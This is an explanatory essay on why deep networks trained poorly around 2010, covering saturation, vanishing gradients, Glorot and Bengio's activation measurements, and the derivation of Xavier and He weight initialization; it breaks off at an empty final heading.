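# Inspecting network activations to fix training in early deep learning

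## How deep networks were trained around 2010, and why they often failed

An artificial neural network is a program that uses layers of simple arithmetic units to turn an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a label. A training procedure gradually adjusts the numbers inside those units using examples. Deep learning means doing this with many layers, and around 2010 it worked only some of the time. Networks that should have improved with extra layers often did worse or did not train at all.

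A few researchers responded by inspecting quantities inside the network, not just its final score. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, tracked what happened in each layer of networks that trained badly and proposed a new rule for choosing the random numbers a network starts from. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus later made pictures of what the layers of AlexNet, a celebrated image classifier, responded to, and changed its design. In 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues adapted Glorot and Bengio's rule to a newer kind of unit. It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from inspection, and even posing that question precisely requires some technical background.

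### Weights, loss and backpropagation

A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed curve, the activation function. The result, called the unit's activation, becomes an input to the next layer. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Training also needs a measure of error, called the loss. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) used half the squared difference between the network's output and the desired one, summed over all outputs and examples.

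Gradient descent reduces the loss in small steps. For each weight, it computes the derivative of the loss, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. It then multiplies the derivative by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. Backpropagation computes all the derivatives together. A forward pass computes the activations from the bottom layer to the top. A backward pass then applies the chain rule from the top layer down, using the derivatives from each layer to compute those of the layer below.

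The smallest network with two layers of weights has one input, one hidden unit, one output and no biases. In this example, the input is 2 and the desired output is 1. The first weight is 0.5, so the hidden unit receives 1. Its sigmoid activation function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns 1 into 0.731. The second weight is 2, so the output is 1.462. The loss is half the squared error, or 0.462²/2 = 0.107.

The backward pass starts with the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, which is 0.462. The second weight multiplies an activation of 0.731, so its derivative is 0.462 × 0.731 = 0.338. The first weight's derivative is the product of 0.462, the second weight (2), the slope of the sigmoid at 1 (0.197), and the input (2), which is about 0.36. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights move to 0.464 and 1.966, and the loss falls to 0.084. Real training repeats this step, often millions of times,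 on many weights at once.

The derivative for the first weight is a product, and each extra layer would multiply it by another weight and another slope. Much of the trouble with deep networks comes from this repeated multiplication.

The weights also need starting values, called the network's initialization. If they all start equal, the units of a layer compute the same thing, receive the same derivatives and remain copies of one another. Rumelhart and colleagues therefore began with small random weights, drawn uniformly between −0.3 and 0.3 for a network that learned to detect mirror symmetry. By 2010 a common rule drew each weight uniformly between −1/√k and 1/√k, where k is the unit's fan-in, the number of connections coming into it. For a unit with 1,000 inputs, the weights started between about −0.03 and 0.03. Much of this was craft knowledge. *Efficient Backprop* (Le Cun, Bottou and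 colleagues, 1998) had collected some of the tricks and offered explanations of why they work.

### Activation functions and saturation

The activation function has to bend, because a stack of purely linear layers collapses into a single linear formula. Three curves matter here. The sigmoid squeezes any input into the range from 0 to 1. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(x) = (e^x − e^(−x))/(e^x + e^(−x)), has the same S shape but runs from −1 to 1. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. What matters for the backward pass is their slopes:

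| Input | Slope of sigmoid | Slope of tanh | Slope of ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.0066 | 0.00018 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 1 | jumps from 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.071 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 0.00018 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.00000001 | 1 |

A sigmoid unit that receives 10 is saturated: its output sits on a flat part of the curve, and almost no gradient passes through it. The two-weight network shows the damage. Raise its first weight from 0.5 to 5, so that the hidden unit receives 10. The output is now almost exactly 2 and the loss is 0.5, nearly five times what it was. Yet the derivative for the first weight has dropped from 0.36 to 0.00018, a factor of two thousand. The network is further from the right answer than before, and the weight at fault barely moves. (The second weight can still learn. Saturation blocks only what lies below the saturated unit.)

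Tanh also saturates at both ends, and does so at smaller inputs than the sigmoid. But pushing activations towards zero harms only sigmoid units, because a sigmoid unit that outputs 0 is completely saturated, while a tanh unit that outputs 0 is at its steepest point. ReLU is flat only for negative inputs.

### Vanishing and exploding gradients

The gradient can vanish even when no unit is saturated. In a chain of linear units that all have the weight w, t layers multiply the input by w^t. After fifty layers, the signal has shrunk to half a percent of its original size if w is 0.9, or grown 117-fold if w is 1.1. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the same weights and, if the activation functions are nonlinear, by their slopes as well.

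Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, derived a condition under which gradients vanish in networks that process a sequence by applying the same weights at every step. Such a network, written out step by step, is a very deep layered network, so the same argument applies to layered networks in general. Going back one layer multiplies the gradient by the layer's weight matrix and by the slopes of its units' activation functions. These slopes are at most 1 for tanh and 1/4 for the sigmoid. So if the weight matrix stretches every vector by a factor of less than 1 (for tanh) or less than 4 (for the sigmoid), each layer shrinks the gradient by at least some fixed proportion, and the gradient decays exponentially with depth. Pascanu and colleagues stated the condition in terms of the matrix's largest eigenvalue, but their proof requires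 the largest stretch factor, which is bigger for many matrices.

In a chain of single sigmoid units with weights of 1, ten layers leave at most a quarter to the tenth power of the gradient, or about one millionth, and only when every unit is at the midpoint of its curve. Larger weights can compensate, but they also push units towards saturation. Weights must exceed a threshold for the gradient to explode, but exceeding it does not guarantee an explosion.

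When gradients vanish, the lowest layers hardly change, so the upper layers have to learn from the random transformation of the input that the lower layers started with. Exploding gradients can throw the weights far from where they were in a single step. Pascanu and colleagues plotted the loss of a one-unit network run for fifty steps and found a steep wall, where an ordinary gradient step moves the weights a long way. They proposed capping the length of the step, which is known as gradient clipping, and justified it by analyzing toy cases like this one.

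Activations are also scaled repeatedly, layer by layer, on the forward pass. If every layer narrows their spread, the top layer receives nearly the same numbers whatever the input. The size of the starting weights affects the scaling in both the forward and backward passes, so initialization is an obvious possible cause when a deep network will not train, though it was not the leading explanation in 2010.

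### Pre-training one layer at a time

The breakthrough of 2006 was a way to avoid training all the layers together from a random start. Geoffrey Hinton's group and others trained the first layer alone, without labels, to capture the main patterns in the data. They then froze it, fed its outputs to the second layer, trained that layer in the same way, and repeated the process for each remaining layer. Finally, they added an output layer and trained the whole network on labelled examples by backpropagation, a stage known as fine-tuning. The whole procedure is called unsupervised pre-training.

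A layer trained without labels needs some other training objective. In one version, the denoising autoencoder, the experimenter sets a random part of the input to zero and trains the layer so that a decoder can restore the original from its activations. Copying the input would not recover the missing values, so the layer has to learn regularities in the data. Hinton's version used restricted Boltzmann machines, small probability models of which input and hidden unit values tend to occur together.

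Unsupervised pre-training worked, and Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010) tried to find out why in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* They trained networks with one to five hidden layers on MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, and repeated the runs from as many as 400 random initializations to rule out luck. With pre-training, the error fell steadily from one hidden layer to four, then rose at five. Without it, the error rose after two layers, the results varied more and more between runs, and five-layer networks could not be trained effectively.

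Erhan and colleagues tested whether pre-training helps simply by leaving the weights at a better size, and concluded that it does not. They pre-trained a network, recorded the distribution of its weights and biases in each layer, and drew new random values from those distributions. This gave them a network with weights of the right size but none of the learned structure. With two hidden layers, the average test error was 1.77% from the usual random start, 1.69% from the redrawn weights and 1.37% with real pre-training. With one hidden layer, the redrawn weights did slightly worse than the usual ones.

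That is fair for the networks in the test, but they had only one or two hidden layers, so the products are short and the size of the weights can have little effect. The test did not include the five-layer networks, which were the ones that failed. The weight distribution that pre-training produces also may not be the one that carries signals best through many layers. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a different weight scale would have made the deep networks train successfully.

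Their explanation was that pre-training acts as a regularizer, steering training towards solutions that do better on new data. The evidence for this is decent. At the same level of training loss, pre-trained networks had lower test loss, and pre-training hurt networks with small layers, as one would expect of an extra constraint. But this explains why pre-trained networks generalize better, not why a five-layer network fails to train from a random start. Glorot and Bengio also pointed out that training layer by layer with labels, without any unsupervised stage, had beaten the ordinary method too, so learning from unlabelled data could not be the full explanation. Glorot and Bengio set pre-training aside and studied what was going wrong in the plain network.

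In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) found that networks of ReLUs could reach their best performance without pre-training when labelled data were plentiful.

### Images, convolution and ImageNet

The networks described so far connect every unit to every unit of the layer below. This is wasteful for images, because the network must learn to detect the same pattern, such as an edge, separately at each position. A convolutional network uses filters instead. A filter is a small grid of weights, say 5 by 5, that slides across the image and computes one weighted sum at each position. The resulting grid of activations, called a feature map, shows where the filter's pattern occurs in the image. A 5-by-5 filter has 25 weights, while a fully connected unit needs 784 for a 28-by-28 image.

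A filter's stride is the number of pixels it moves between one position and the next. On a 28-by-28 image, a 5-by-5 filter gives a 24-by-24 map with a stride of 1 and a 12-by-12 map with a stride of 2. A larger stride saves computation but loses detail. Pooling also shrinks the map, typically by keeping only the largest activation in each small block, so that the exact position of a pattern matters less. The designer chooses the filter size and stride before training. Gradient descent does not adjust them, so a person has to notice if they are bad choices.

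The main test for such networks was ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labeled with nouns from WordNet, a dictionary that orders nouns in a hierarchy. The yearly contest built on it used 1,000 categories and over a million training images. Its usual score is the top-5 error, the share of images whose correct label is not among the network's five highest-ranked ones. If the label is "beaver" and the network ranks "otter" first and "beaver" third, the answer counts as correct. Allowing five guesses makes sense because many photographs show several things but have only one label. Zeiler and Fergus examined AlexNet, the network that won the contest in 2012.

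### Two kinds of inspection, and four questions

Researchers can inspect a network in two rather different ways. Inspection by statistics means measuring the average activation in each layer, its spread, the share of saturated units, and the size of the gradients, which doesn't require knowing what any single unit is for. Inspection by meaning means working out what a unit represents.

The second kind is as old as backpropagation. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on the family trees of 12 English and 12 Italian people and drew the weights of six hidden units. One unit mostly separated the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. They made the weights decay slightly during training to make them easier to interpret. Erhan and colleagues examined networks trained on digits by searching for the input image that most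 strongly activates a given unit. In their pre-trained networks, first-layer units seemed to pick out strokes, second-layer units parts of digits, and third-layer units whole digits. Without pre-training, the second and third layers were harder to read. Erhan and colleagues also warned that one image per unit hides the variety of patterns that can activate it. Saturation can be measured directly, but someone has to look at a picture of a filter to decide what is wrong with it.

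One question to settle for each of the famous cases is whether inspecting the network suggested the change. A plot that prompted a fix is better evidence that inspection helped than one drawn afterwards to explain the fix, and papers do not always make the order clear.

Pre-training gave the best results in 2010. To improve on them, a new random initialization had to outperform pre-training, not just the older random initialization.

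Somebody might have found such a fix without inspecting activations. Trial and error takes little effort when the change is a single number, such as a stride, and a derivation on paper may lead to the same fix as a measurement. Glorot and colleagues argued for the ReLU partly on the ground that it was a better model of biological neurons, which they could not have learned from a plot of activations.

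Layer-wise pre-training was the main success of 2006, but by 2011 some of the best networks could be trained without it.

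## What Glorot and Bengio measured inside networks during training

Glorot and Bengio varied the activation function, the depth and the starting weights of their networks. Otherwise they mostly watched what happened during training.

### The networks and the images

The networks had one to five hidden layers of 1,000 units each. The output layer was a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the loss was the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct label. Glorot and Bengio found that this loss worked much better for classification than the older squared error. They plotted both losses for a small tanh network while varying two of its weights, and the squared error had worse plateaus, which are flat regions where gradient descent becomes very slow.

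Glorot and Bengio trained with mini-batches, so each update followed the average gradient over ten images. They initialized the biases to 0 and the weights by the common rule based on fan-in. For each type of network, they picked the learning rate that gave the lowest error on separate validation images after 5 million updates. This makes the comparison fairer, since a network can fail just because its steps are the wrong size.

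Most of the published plots come from Shapeset-3×2, a set of synthetic images. A program drew one or two shapes on a 32-by-32-pixel grey-scale image, each a triangle, a parallelogram or an ellipse, with random position, size, angle and shade. The network had to name the shapes, choosing from nine possible answers (three single shapes and six pairs). Because the program could produce as many images as training needed, poor results on Shapeset meant that optimization had failed, not that the network had memorized a small training set. The study therefore examined optimization, whereas Erhan and colleagues favoured the explanation that pre-training mainly helps a network generalize.

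Glorot and Bengio also used MNIST and two sets of small photographs, each with ten classes. CIFAR-10 has 32-by-32 colour images of things like frogs and trucks, and Small-ImageNet has 37-by-37 grey-scale images in broad classes like reptiles and furniture. They reported similar behaviour on all of these datasets.

Glorot and Bengio ran the same 300 test images through the network at different points in training and computed the mean, standard deviation and histogram of each hidden layer's activations. They were looking for saturation and for the opposite problem, units that stay so close to the middle of their activation curve that they act as linear units, in which case the extra layers add nothing.

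### Sigmoid networks and the collapse of the top layer

In a sigmoid network with four hidden layers, the activations of the top hidden layer dropped almost to 0 very early in training, while the average activations of the other three stayed above 0.5. The top layer remained saturated until around epoch 100, when it slowly began to recover by itself, which Glorot and Bengio called a big surprise. As it recovered, the first hidden layer began to saturate. A network with five hidden layers remained saturated throughout training.

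Their hypothesis begins with the lower layers, which are random at first. The top hidden layer's activations vary from image to image, but not in a way that helps predict the label. The output layer adds its biases to a weighted sum of these activations. The biases learn quickly and can capture whatever does not depend on the image, such as how common each class is. The activations add mostly noise, so shrinking their contribution lowers the loss. Gradient descent can do this by pushing the activations themselves towards 0.

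An activation near 0 would be harmless for a tanh unit, but a sigmoid unit can only reach it by saturating. The slope of a sigmoid is a(1 − a), where a is its activation, so a unit at 0.5 has a slope of 0.25 and a unit at 0.01 has a slope of 0.0099. At 0.01, the gradient that reaches the lower layers is therefore about 25 times weaker. Those layers hardly learn, so their features remain useless to the output layer. Glorot and Bengio suggested that the four-layer network escaped saturation because its lower layers did improve, very slowly, until the top layer's activations became useful. Even then, it ended with a higher test error than networks with symmetric activation functions.

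Two observations fit this account. Tanh networks did not show the collapse, and neither did sigmoid networks with unsupervised pre-training, whose lower layers are useful from the beginning. But pre-training changes many things at once, and Glorot and Bengio did not test the intermediate steps of the explanation. For example, they could have frozen the output biases and checked whether the top layer still collapsed.

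Later work points to a second cause. With the common starting weights, each sigmoid layer shrinks the gradient about sevenfold before any unit has saturated, because the weights multiply it by about 0.58 and the sigmoid's slope multiplies it by at most 0.25. The gradient at the bottom hidden layer would begin at roughly 1/2,300 of its size at the top one in the five-layer network, and about 1/330 in the four-layer network. That could be why the four-layer network escaped saturation and the five-layer one did not, but this is a guess, since the study's gradient plots are all for tanh networks.

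*Successfully and Efficiently Training Deep Multi-layer Perceptrons with Logistic Activation Function* (Yilmaz and Poli, 2022) gives it some support. Yilmaz and Poli trained sigmoid networks with 10 and 15 hidden layers on six small classification problems, with 30 runs for each setting. Networks whose starting weights had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 never solved any of the problems, and neither did networks with Xavier initialization. When the starting weights instead had a negative average of −8 divided by the number of units in the layer (but never below −1), nearly all the networks trained. Yilmaz and Poli also measured the size of the first weight change in each layer before training. In the lower layers, it was close to zero when the weights averaged 0 and clearly larger with a suitable negative average.

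Besides weights with a negative average, weights that averaged 0 but had a much larger spread also worked in the same experiments, though the networks typically needed several thousand epochs before they began to improve. All the runs used the same learning rate, so the methods that failed might have done somewhat better with tuning. Still, the sigmoid can evidently work in a deep network with suitable initial weights. Glorot and Bengio advised against sigmoids when starting from small random weights, and that limited advice holds up well.

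Xu, Huang and Li (2016), in *Revise Saturated Activation Functions*, changed the activation function instead of the weights. At 0, the sigmoid has a value of 1/2 and a slope of 1/4, while tanh has a value of 0 and a slope of 1. They multiplied the sigmoid by 4 and subtracted 2, which gives it the same value and slope as tanh at 0 but leaves it flat at both ends. In a 33-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, training with the plain sigmoid diverged. The rescaled sigmoid reached a test accuracy of 59.1%, compared with 62.0% for tanh.

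This is consistent with Glorot and Bengio's hypothesis, because an output of 0 is no longer a saturated value. It is equally consistent with the shrinking-gradient explanation, because the slope has changed too. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) argues that the sigmoid is a poor choice for deep networks because its curve does not pass through the origin.

Xu and colleagues went further and disputed that saturation slows learning at all. They multiplied the negative half of tanh by 0.25. The resulting function still saturates at both ends, yet it reached 70.4%, above the ReLU's 67.9% and level with the 70.6% of the leaky ReLU, a variant that keeps a small slope for negative inputs. They suggested that the inputs to the units may stay near 0, so that only the shape of the curve there matters. If so, their result does not really conflict with the 2010 study, because the units never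 enter the flat regions. Xu and colleagues did not report the activations inside their networks, which would have settled the point.

### Tanh and softsign networks

Tanh networks also saturated, but in a different order, starting with the first hidden layer and moving up the network one layer at a time. Glorot and Bengio tracked this with the standard deviation of each layer's activations and their 98th percentile, the value that only the highest 2% exceed. By the end of training, the activations clustered mostly near −1 and 1 or around 0, and the lower layers were heavily saturated.

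Glorot and Bengio had no explanation, writing that "Why this is happening remains to be understood." *On weight initialization in deep neural networks* (Kumar, 2017) offered one based on the starting weights. The common rule for setting these weights makes the variance of the activations fall threefold from each layer to the next, so the first layer's activations are the most widely spread and the closest to the flat parts of the activation function's curve, while those in later layers are nearer to 0.

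That explains the order, but not why the activations grow during training. Glorot and Bengio also found that, as training progressed, the gradients on the weights became larger in the lower layers than in the upper ones. This may help explain the growth, since larger gradients could make the lower weights grow faster and push their units into saturation sooner. They reported both trends without connecting them.

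Lee, Choi and Kim (2024) continued the research on tanh saturation in *Robust Weight Initialization for Tanh Neural Networks with Fixed Point Analysis*. They studied the function tanh(ax), which describes a single tanh unit with weight a. Applying it repeatedly imitates a chain of such units. If a is 1 or less, any starting value shrinks towards 0. If a is 2, any positive value settles at about 0.96, an output at which the slope of tanh is below 0.1. Lee and colleagues used this analysis to choose starting weights that limit saturation. Their networks trained faster than with Xavier initialization and were less sensitive to changes in network size.

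The third activation function in the 2010 study was the softsign, x/(1 + |x|). It runs from −1 to 1 like tanh but flattens much more slowly. At an input of 5 its slope is 0.028, about 150 times that of tanh. Tanh is steeper for inputs between roughly −1.6 and 1.6.

In softsign networks, the activations of all layers spread together, quickly at first and then slowly, rather than saturating one layer after another. At the end of training, many activations lay between 0.6 and 0.8 or between −0.6 and −0.8, where the softsign curve bends from steep to flat. Glorot and Bengio considered these ranges good because the units are clearly non-linear there and gradients still flow well.

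The softsign's slope is fairly small even at its knees. At activation a, the slope is (1 − |a|)², which is 0.16 at an activation of 0.6 and only 0.04 at 0.8. A tanh unit has to reach 0.98 before its slope falls that low. The softsign networks were better off because the tanh units had gone all the way to the ends of their range.

Bergstra and colleagues, Bengio among them, derived the softsign by simplifying a model that neuroscientists had fitted to the responses of cells in the macaque visual cortex, rather than by looking at saturated networks. In that model, the response levels off more gently than tanh. Their paper introducing the softsign, reprinted in Desjardins (2009), *Training Deep Convolutional Architectures for Vision*, compares it with tanh in networks with a single hidden layer. With ordinary units, the softsign lowered the test error from 19.9% to 16.6% on an easier version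 of Shapeset and from 1.9% to 1.8% on MNIST, but raised it from 83.9% to 85.5% on photographs from Flickr.

Bergstra and colleagues later conjectured that the softsign did better than tanh because its gradient is larger for almost all inputs. This is true over most of the number line, but not near 0, where units usually start. The saturation plots of 2010 gave the conjecture some support by showing that tanh units end up in the range where the softsign's gradient is larger. Inspection helped explain why the softsign did better, but it was not the reason the softsign was tried.

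### Gradients from layer to layer

Glorot and Bengio next measured the back-propagated gradient at each layer, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to the inputs of that layer's units. Just after tanh networks were initialized in the usual way, this gradient was smaller at each layer than at the layer above.

Glorot and Bengio credited this observation to David Bradley, a roboticist who had made it in networks of linear units. His doctoral thesis, *Learning In Modular Systems* (2010), which they cited as a 2009 work, dealt with robots whose software consists of separate modules for tasks such as classifying terrain and planning a path. Tuning such modules together is the same problem as training a deep network. Gradient descent could do it for two or three modules, but it rarely worked for longer chains, except in convolutional networks.

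To measure the shrinkage, Glorot and Bengio computed each layer's Jacobian, the table of derivatives of its activations with respect to those of the layer below. The Jacobian's singular values are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks small changes in different directions. They averaged about 0.5 with the common starting weights and about 0.8 with the starting weights Glorot and Bengio proposed, which are √3 (about 1.7) times larger when all layers have the same width.

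A signal with no preferred direction grows or shrinks by the root mean square of the singular values, which is larger than their plain average. An average of 0.8 with the new weights therefore doesn't have to mean that each layer loses a fifth of the signal. For a large square random matrix that preserves the size of such signals exactly, the average singular value is 8/(3π), or about 0.85. The same matrix with weights √3 times smaller has an average of 0.49. The measured averages of 0.8 and 0.5 are thus close to what purely linear layers would give, which fits the idea that tanh units start out on the nearly straight part of their curve.

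The gradients on the weights themselves brought another surprise: they were about the same size in every layer, even though the back-propagated gradient was shrinking. The reason is that the gradient on a weight is the product of the activation that enters it from below and the back-propagated gradient that arrives from above. Small starting weights shrink both. If each layer halves whatever passes through it, in either direction, the two effects cancel:

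| Hidden layer | Size of incoming activations | Back-propagated gradient | Gradient on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (top) | 1/16 | 1 | 1/16 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/16 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/16 |

So in a tanh network, the weights of all layers start with equally weak gradients, and in principle a larger learning rate can make up for that. The cancellation does not work for sigmoid networks. Their activations start around 0.5 in every layer, so nothing offsets the shrinking gradient, and the lowest layers' weights get the weakest gradients.

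Once training began, the weight gradients did not stay equal across layers. They drifted apart, with the largest in the lower layers, and the back-propagated gradients soon began to grow towards the input instead of shrinking. The drift was strongest with the common starting weights. The new ones kept the weight gradients closer in size throughout training, and Glorot and Bengio thought this might be one of their advantages, because a single learning rate cannot suit layers whose gradients differ greatly. They could not derive these results, because their calculations assume that the weights are independent of the activations and that the units are linear, and both assumptions fail once the network has learned something.

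In these tanh networks, then, the familiar claim that lower layers receive almost no gradient is true only of the back-propagated gradient, and only for a short time after training starts.

### What the two kinds of plot recommended

Glorot and Bengio's saturation plots and gradient plots supported different changes. People often combine the two when they summarize the study, saying that units saturate, the gradient vanishes, and better starting weights fix both problems.

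The saturation plots were evidence against the sigmoid and in favour of activation functions that are symmetric around 0, preferably ones that flatten slowly. Le Cun and colleagues had already argued in 1998 that the sigmoid slows learning because its average output is not 0. Glorot and Bengio also identified a failure specific to deep networks, the collapse of the top hidden layer, and proposed a mechanism for it.

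The gradient measurements pointed to a new scale for the starting weights, for reasons that had little to do with saturation. When the gradient shrinks in a newly initialized tanh network, the weights are too small and the units are near 0, about as far from saturation as they can be. Larger weights fix this but move the units slightly closer to the flat parts of the curve, so someone who had seen only the saturation plots might well have tried smaller weights.

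With the larger starting weights, tanh networks no longer saturated layer by layer during training, and their activations developed much like those of softsign networks. Glorot and Bengio noted the resemblance but did not explain it. They also observed severe saturation on Shapeset, which they attributed to the difficulty of the task. They thought the severe saturation might be why both softsign and the larger weights made a more visible difference there than on the other image datasets.

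Inspection deserves only part of the credit for Glorot and Bengio's better weight scale. By their account, Bradley's earlier measurements on linear networks prompted the search for it. Glorot and Bengio then derived the scale by working out how the variance of activations and gradients changes from layer to layer, and made their own plots of newly initialized networks to check the theory.

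## How the right scale for the initial weights was derived

Xavier and He initialization come from the same short calculation, which finds how widely to spread the random starting weights so that signals neither shrink nor grow as they pass through the layers. The calculation measures spread by the variance, the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

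The calculation uses two facts about variance. The variance of a sum of uncorrelated random numbers is the sum of their variances, and the variance of the product of two independent random numbers that each average zero is the product of their variances.

### Forwards through a linear network

Glorot and Bengio considered a network that had not started training, and simplified it. They assumed that every unit is on the straight part of its activation curve, where tanh has a slope of 1 and passes its input on almost unchanged. They took the weights to be independent of one another and the input features to have equal variances. The biases start at zero, and the weights average zero. (The algebra also needs inputs that average zero.)

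A unit with n incoming connections multiplies each incoming activation x by a weight W and adds up the n products. Each product has variance Var[W] × Var[x], so the sum has variance

n × Var[W] × Var[x].

Because the slope is 1, this is also the variance of the unit's activation. Each layer therefore multiplies the variance by fan-in × Var[W], and these factors compound with depth. The variance stays constant if every factor is 1:

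fan-in × Var[W] = 1.

In his lecture slides *Parameter initialization*, Fleuret sent 1,000 random inputs with a variance of 1 through four linear layers with fan-ins of 5, 50, 100 and 25. If the weights also have a variance of 1, the formula predicts variances of 5, 250, 25,000 and 625,000 after the four layers. He measured 5.0, 268, 22,856 and 588,038. When he divided each layer's weights by the square root of its fan-in, the variance stayed between 1.04 and 1.24.

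### Backwards, and the compromise

On the backward pass, a unit's gradient is a sum over the units it feeds in the next layer. Each of them contributes its own gradient times the connecting weight, and their number is the fan-out. The same argument then gives a second condition:

fan-out × Var[W] = 1.

Both conditions can hold only when fan-in equals fan-out. For a layer that leads from 1,000 units to 250, the forward condition requires a variance of 1/1,000 and the backward condition a variance of 1/250. Glorot and Bengio proposed to put the average of fan-in and fan-out in place of either one:

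Var[W] = 2/(fan-in + fan-out).

Xavier initialization sets the variance of the weights to 2/(fan-in + fan-out), which is 1/625 in this example. Glorot and Bengio drew the weights uniformly between −a and a, which gives a variance of a²/3, so a has to be √6/√(fan-in + fan-out).

The older rule, with limits of ±1/√fan-in, gives the weights a variance of 1/(3 × fan-in), so fan-in × Var[W] is 1/3 whatever the size of the layer. For layers of 1,000 units, the limit is 0.032 under the older rule and 0.055 under Xavier initialization. Under the older rule, each layer cuts the variance of the activations to a third, so after five layers the variance is 1/243 of its original value and the standard deviation is about a sixteenth. The gradient shrinks by the same factor as it passes back through the layers.

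Tanh units reduce the variance even at the start of training. If the sums entering the first tanh layer have a variance of 1, the layer's outputs have a variance of about 0.4, because tanh flattens the larger values. With Xavier weights and wide layers, the variance after five tanh layers is about 0.10, while the linear formula predicts 1. Smaller inputs shrink less because tanh is nearly linear around zero. Fleuret shows that the software library PyTorch offers a multiplier of 5/3 for the weights of tanh layers.

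### The rule of 1998

The forward condition predates 2010: in *Efficient Backprop* (1998), Le Cun and colleagues advised starting weights with a standard deviation of 1/√fan-in, or a variance of 1/fan-in. They paired this with a stretched activation function, 1.7159 × tanh(2x/3), which maps 1 to 1 and −1 to −1 and so roughly preserves a variance of 1. The hidden layers in Glorot and Bengio's networks all had 1,000 units, so for the weights between them, fan-in equaled fan-out and the 1998 advice gives the same variance as Xavier initialization.

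The common rule of 2010 was too small by a factor of √3, and an online discussion started by Chintala (2014) contains a plausible explanation. Chintala had recommended the weight initialization in the software library Torch, believing that it followed the 1998 advice. Sander Dieleman, who built networks for prediction contests, read the code and noticed that it drew weights uniformly between −1/√fan-in and 1/√fan-in. Somebody had used the intended standard deviation as the limit of the distribution, but a uniform distribution between −a and a has a standard deviation of a/√3. Chintala replied that this was a known bug, left in because it worked slightly better in practice. Glorot and Bengio replaced the same rule, though it may have arisen in some other way. PyTorch's standard linear layer still uses it, according to Fleuret.

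If the common rule did begin as a mistake, part of Xavier initialization's benefit came from restoring a factor of √3 that was already in the 1998 theory. For layers of equal width, Glorot and Bengio derived the same variance as that theory. Bradley's measurements led them to add the backward condition, and they wrote both conditions as products over layers. The products show why omitting the factor hardly matters with one hidden layer but becomes serious with five.

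Dieleman found Chintala's reply puzzling. By the variance calculation, the Torch weights were clearly too small, yet the people using them preferred them. A scale that preserves the signal at the start of training is a sensible default, but it is not necessarily the one that trains best, especially in a network with few layers.

### Why ReLU needs twice the variance

The assumption that units are linear is reasonable for tanh with small inputs, but it fails for ReLU, which sets about half of its inputs to zero however small they are. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) redid the calculation to account for this in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*.

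Let y be the weighted sum that enters a ReLU. With zero biases and weights distributed symmetrically around zero, y is as likely to be negative as positive. The ReLU outputs x = max(0, y). Half of the values become zero and the other half stay as they are, so the average of x² is half the average of y²:

average of x² = ½ Var[y].

The next layer multiplies each x by a fresh weight and adds up the products. Its sums have variance fan-in × Var[W] × (average of x²), which equals ½ × fan-in × Var[W] × Var[y]. The variance therefore stays constant if

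½ × fan-in × Var[W] = 1, or Var[W] = 2/fan-in.

The average of x² is larger than the variance of x, because ReLU outputs are never negative and so have a positive mean. If y is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, x has a mean of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34. The squared mean (0.16) and the variance add up to the required half. The mean matters because the next layer multiplies it by weights with random signs, which adds to the variance of the sums. Using only the variance of x would give a weight variance of about 2.9/fan-in, and the variance of the sums would then grow by almost half in each layer.

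On the backward pass, the slope of a ReLU is 1 for half of the units and 0 for the rest. This halves the variance of the gradient in each layer, so the backward condition is ½ × fan-out × Var[W] = 1. To derive this, He and colleagues had to assume that whether a unit is switched on is independent of the gradient that reaches it. On the forward pass, they also assumed that the activations within a layer are independent of one another, but the algebra in *On weight initialization in deep neural networks* does not require this. Because the weights are freshly drawn with mean zero, their products with the activations are uncorrelated even if the activations are not.

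The following table compares the three rules for layers of 1,000 units. The last two columns show the variance after five layers, starting from a variance of 1.

| Rule | Variance of each weight | Uniform limit with that variance | Five linear layers | Five ReLU layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older rule | 1/3,000 | 0.032 | 1/243 | 1/7,776 |
| Xavier | 1/1,000 | 0.055 | 1 | 1/32 |
| He | 1/500 | 0.077 | 32 | 1 |

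(In fact He and colleagues drew weights from a normal distribution. The calculation involves only the variance, so the shape makes no difference to it.)

No single scale suits every activation function. He and colleagues gave a formula that connects the two rules, for a unit that multiplies negative inputs by a slope a and leaves positive ones alone:

½ × (1 + a²) × fan-in × Var[W] = 1.

The formula for the variance of the initial weights is 2/((1 + a²) × fan-in), where a is the unit's slope for negative inputs. This gives 2/fan-in for a ReLU (a = 0) and 1/fan-in for a linear unit (a = 1). "Delving Deep into Rectifiers" also introduced units that learn a during training, starting from 0.25, for which the variance is 1.88/fan-in.

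*On weight initialization in deep neural networks* proposed a formula for any activation function that is smooth at zero. For the sigmoid, it gives a standard deviation of about 3.6/√fan-in, compared with 1/√fan-in for Xavier weights in layers of equal width. The weights are larger mainly because the sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so they must be about four times larger to make up for it. The derivation is shaky because it treats the sigmoid as a straight line and requires its outputs to have a variance of 1, although numbers between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 1/4. The resulting weights are also large enough to push many units off the straight part of the curve. Still, a ten-layer sigmoid network that stalled with Xavier weights did train with these weights, so the formula may be useful as a rough guide.

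### One condition is enough

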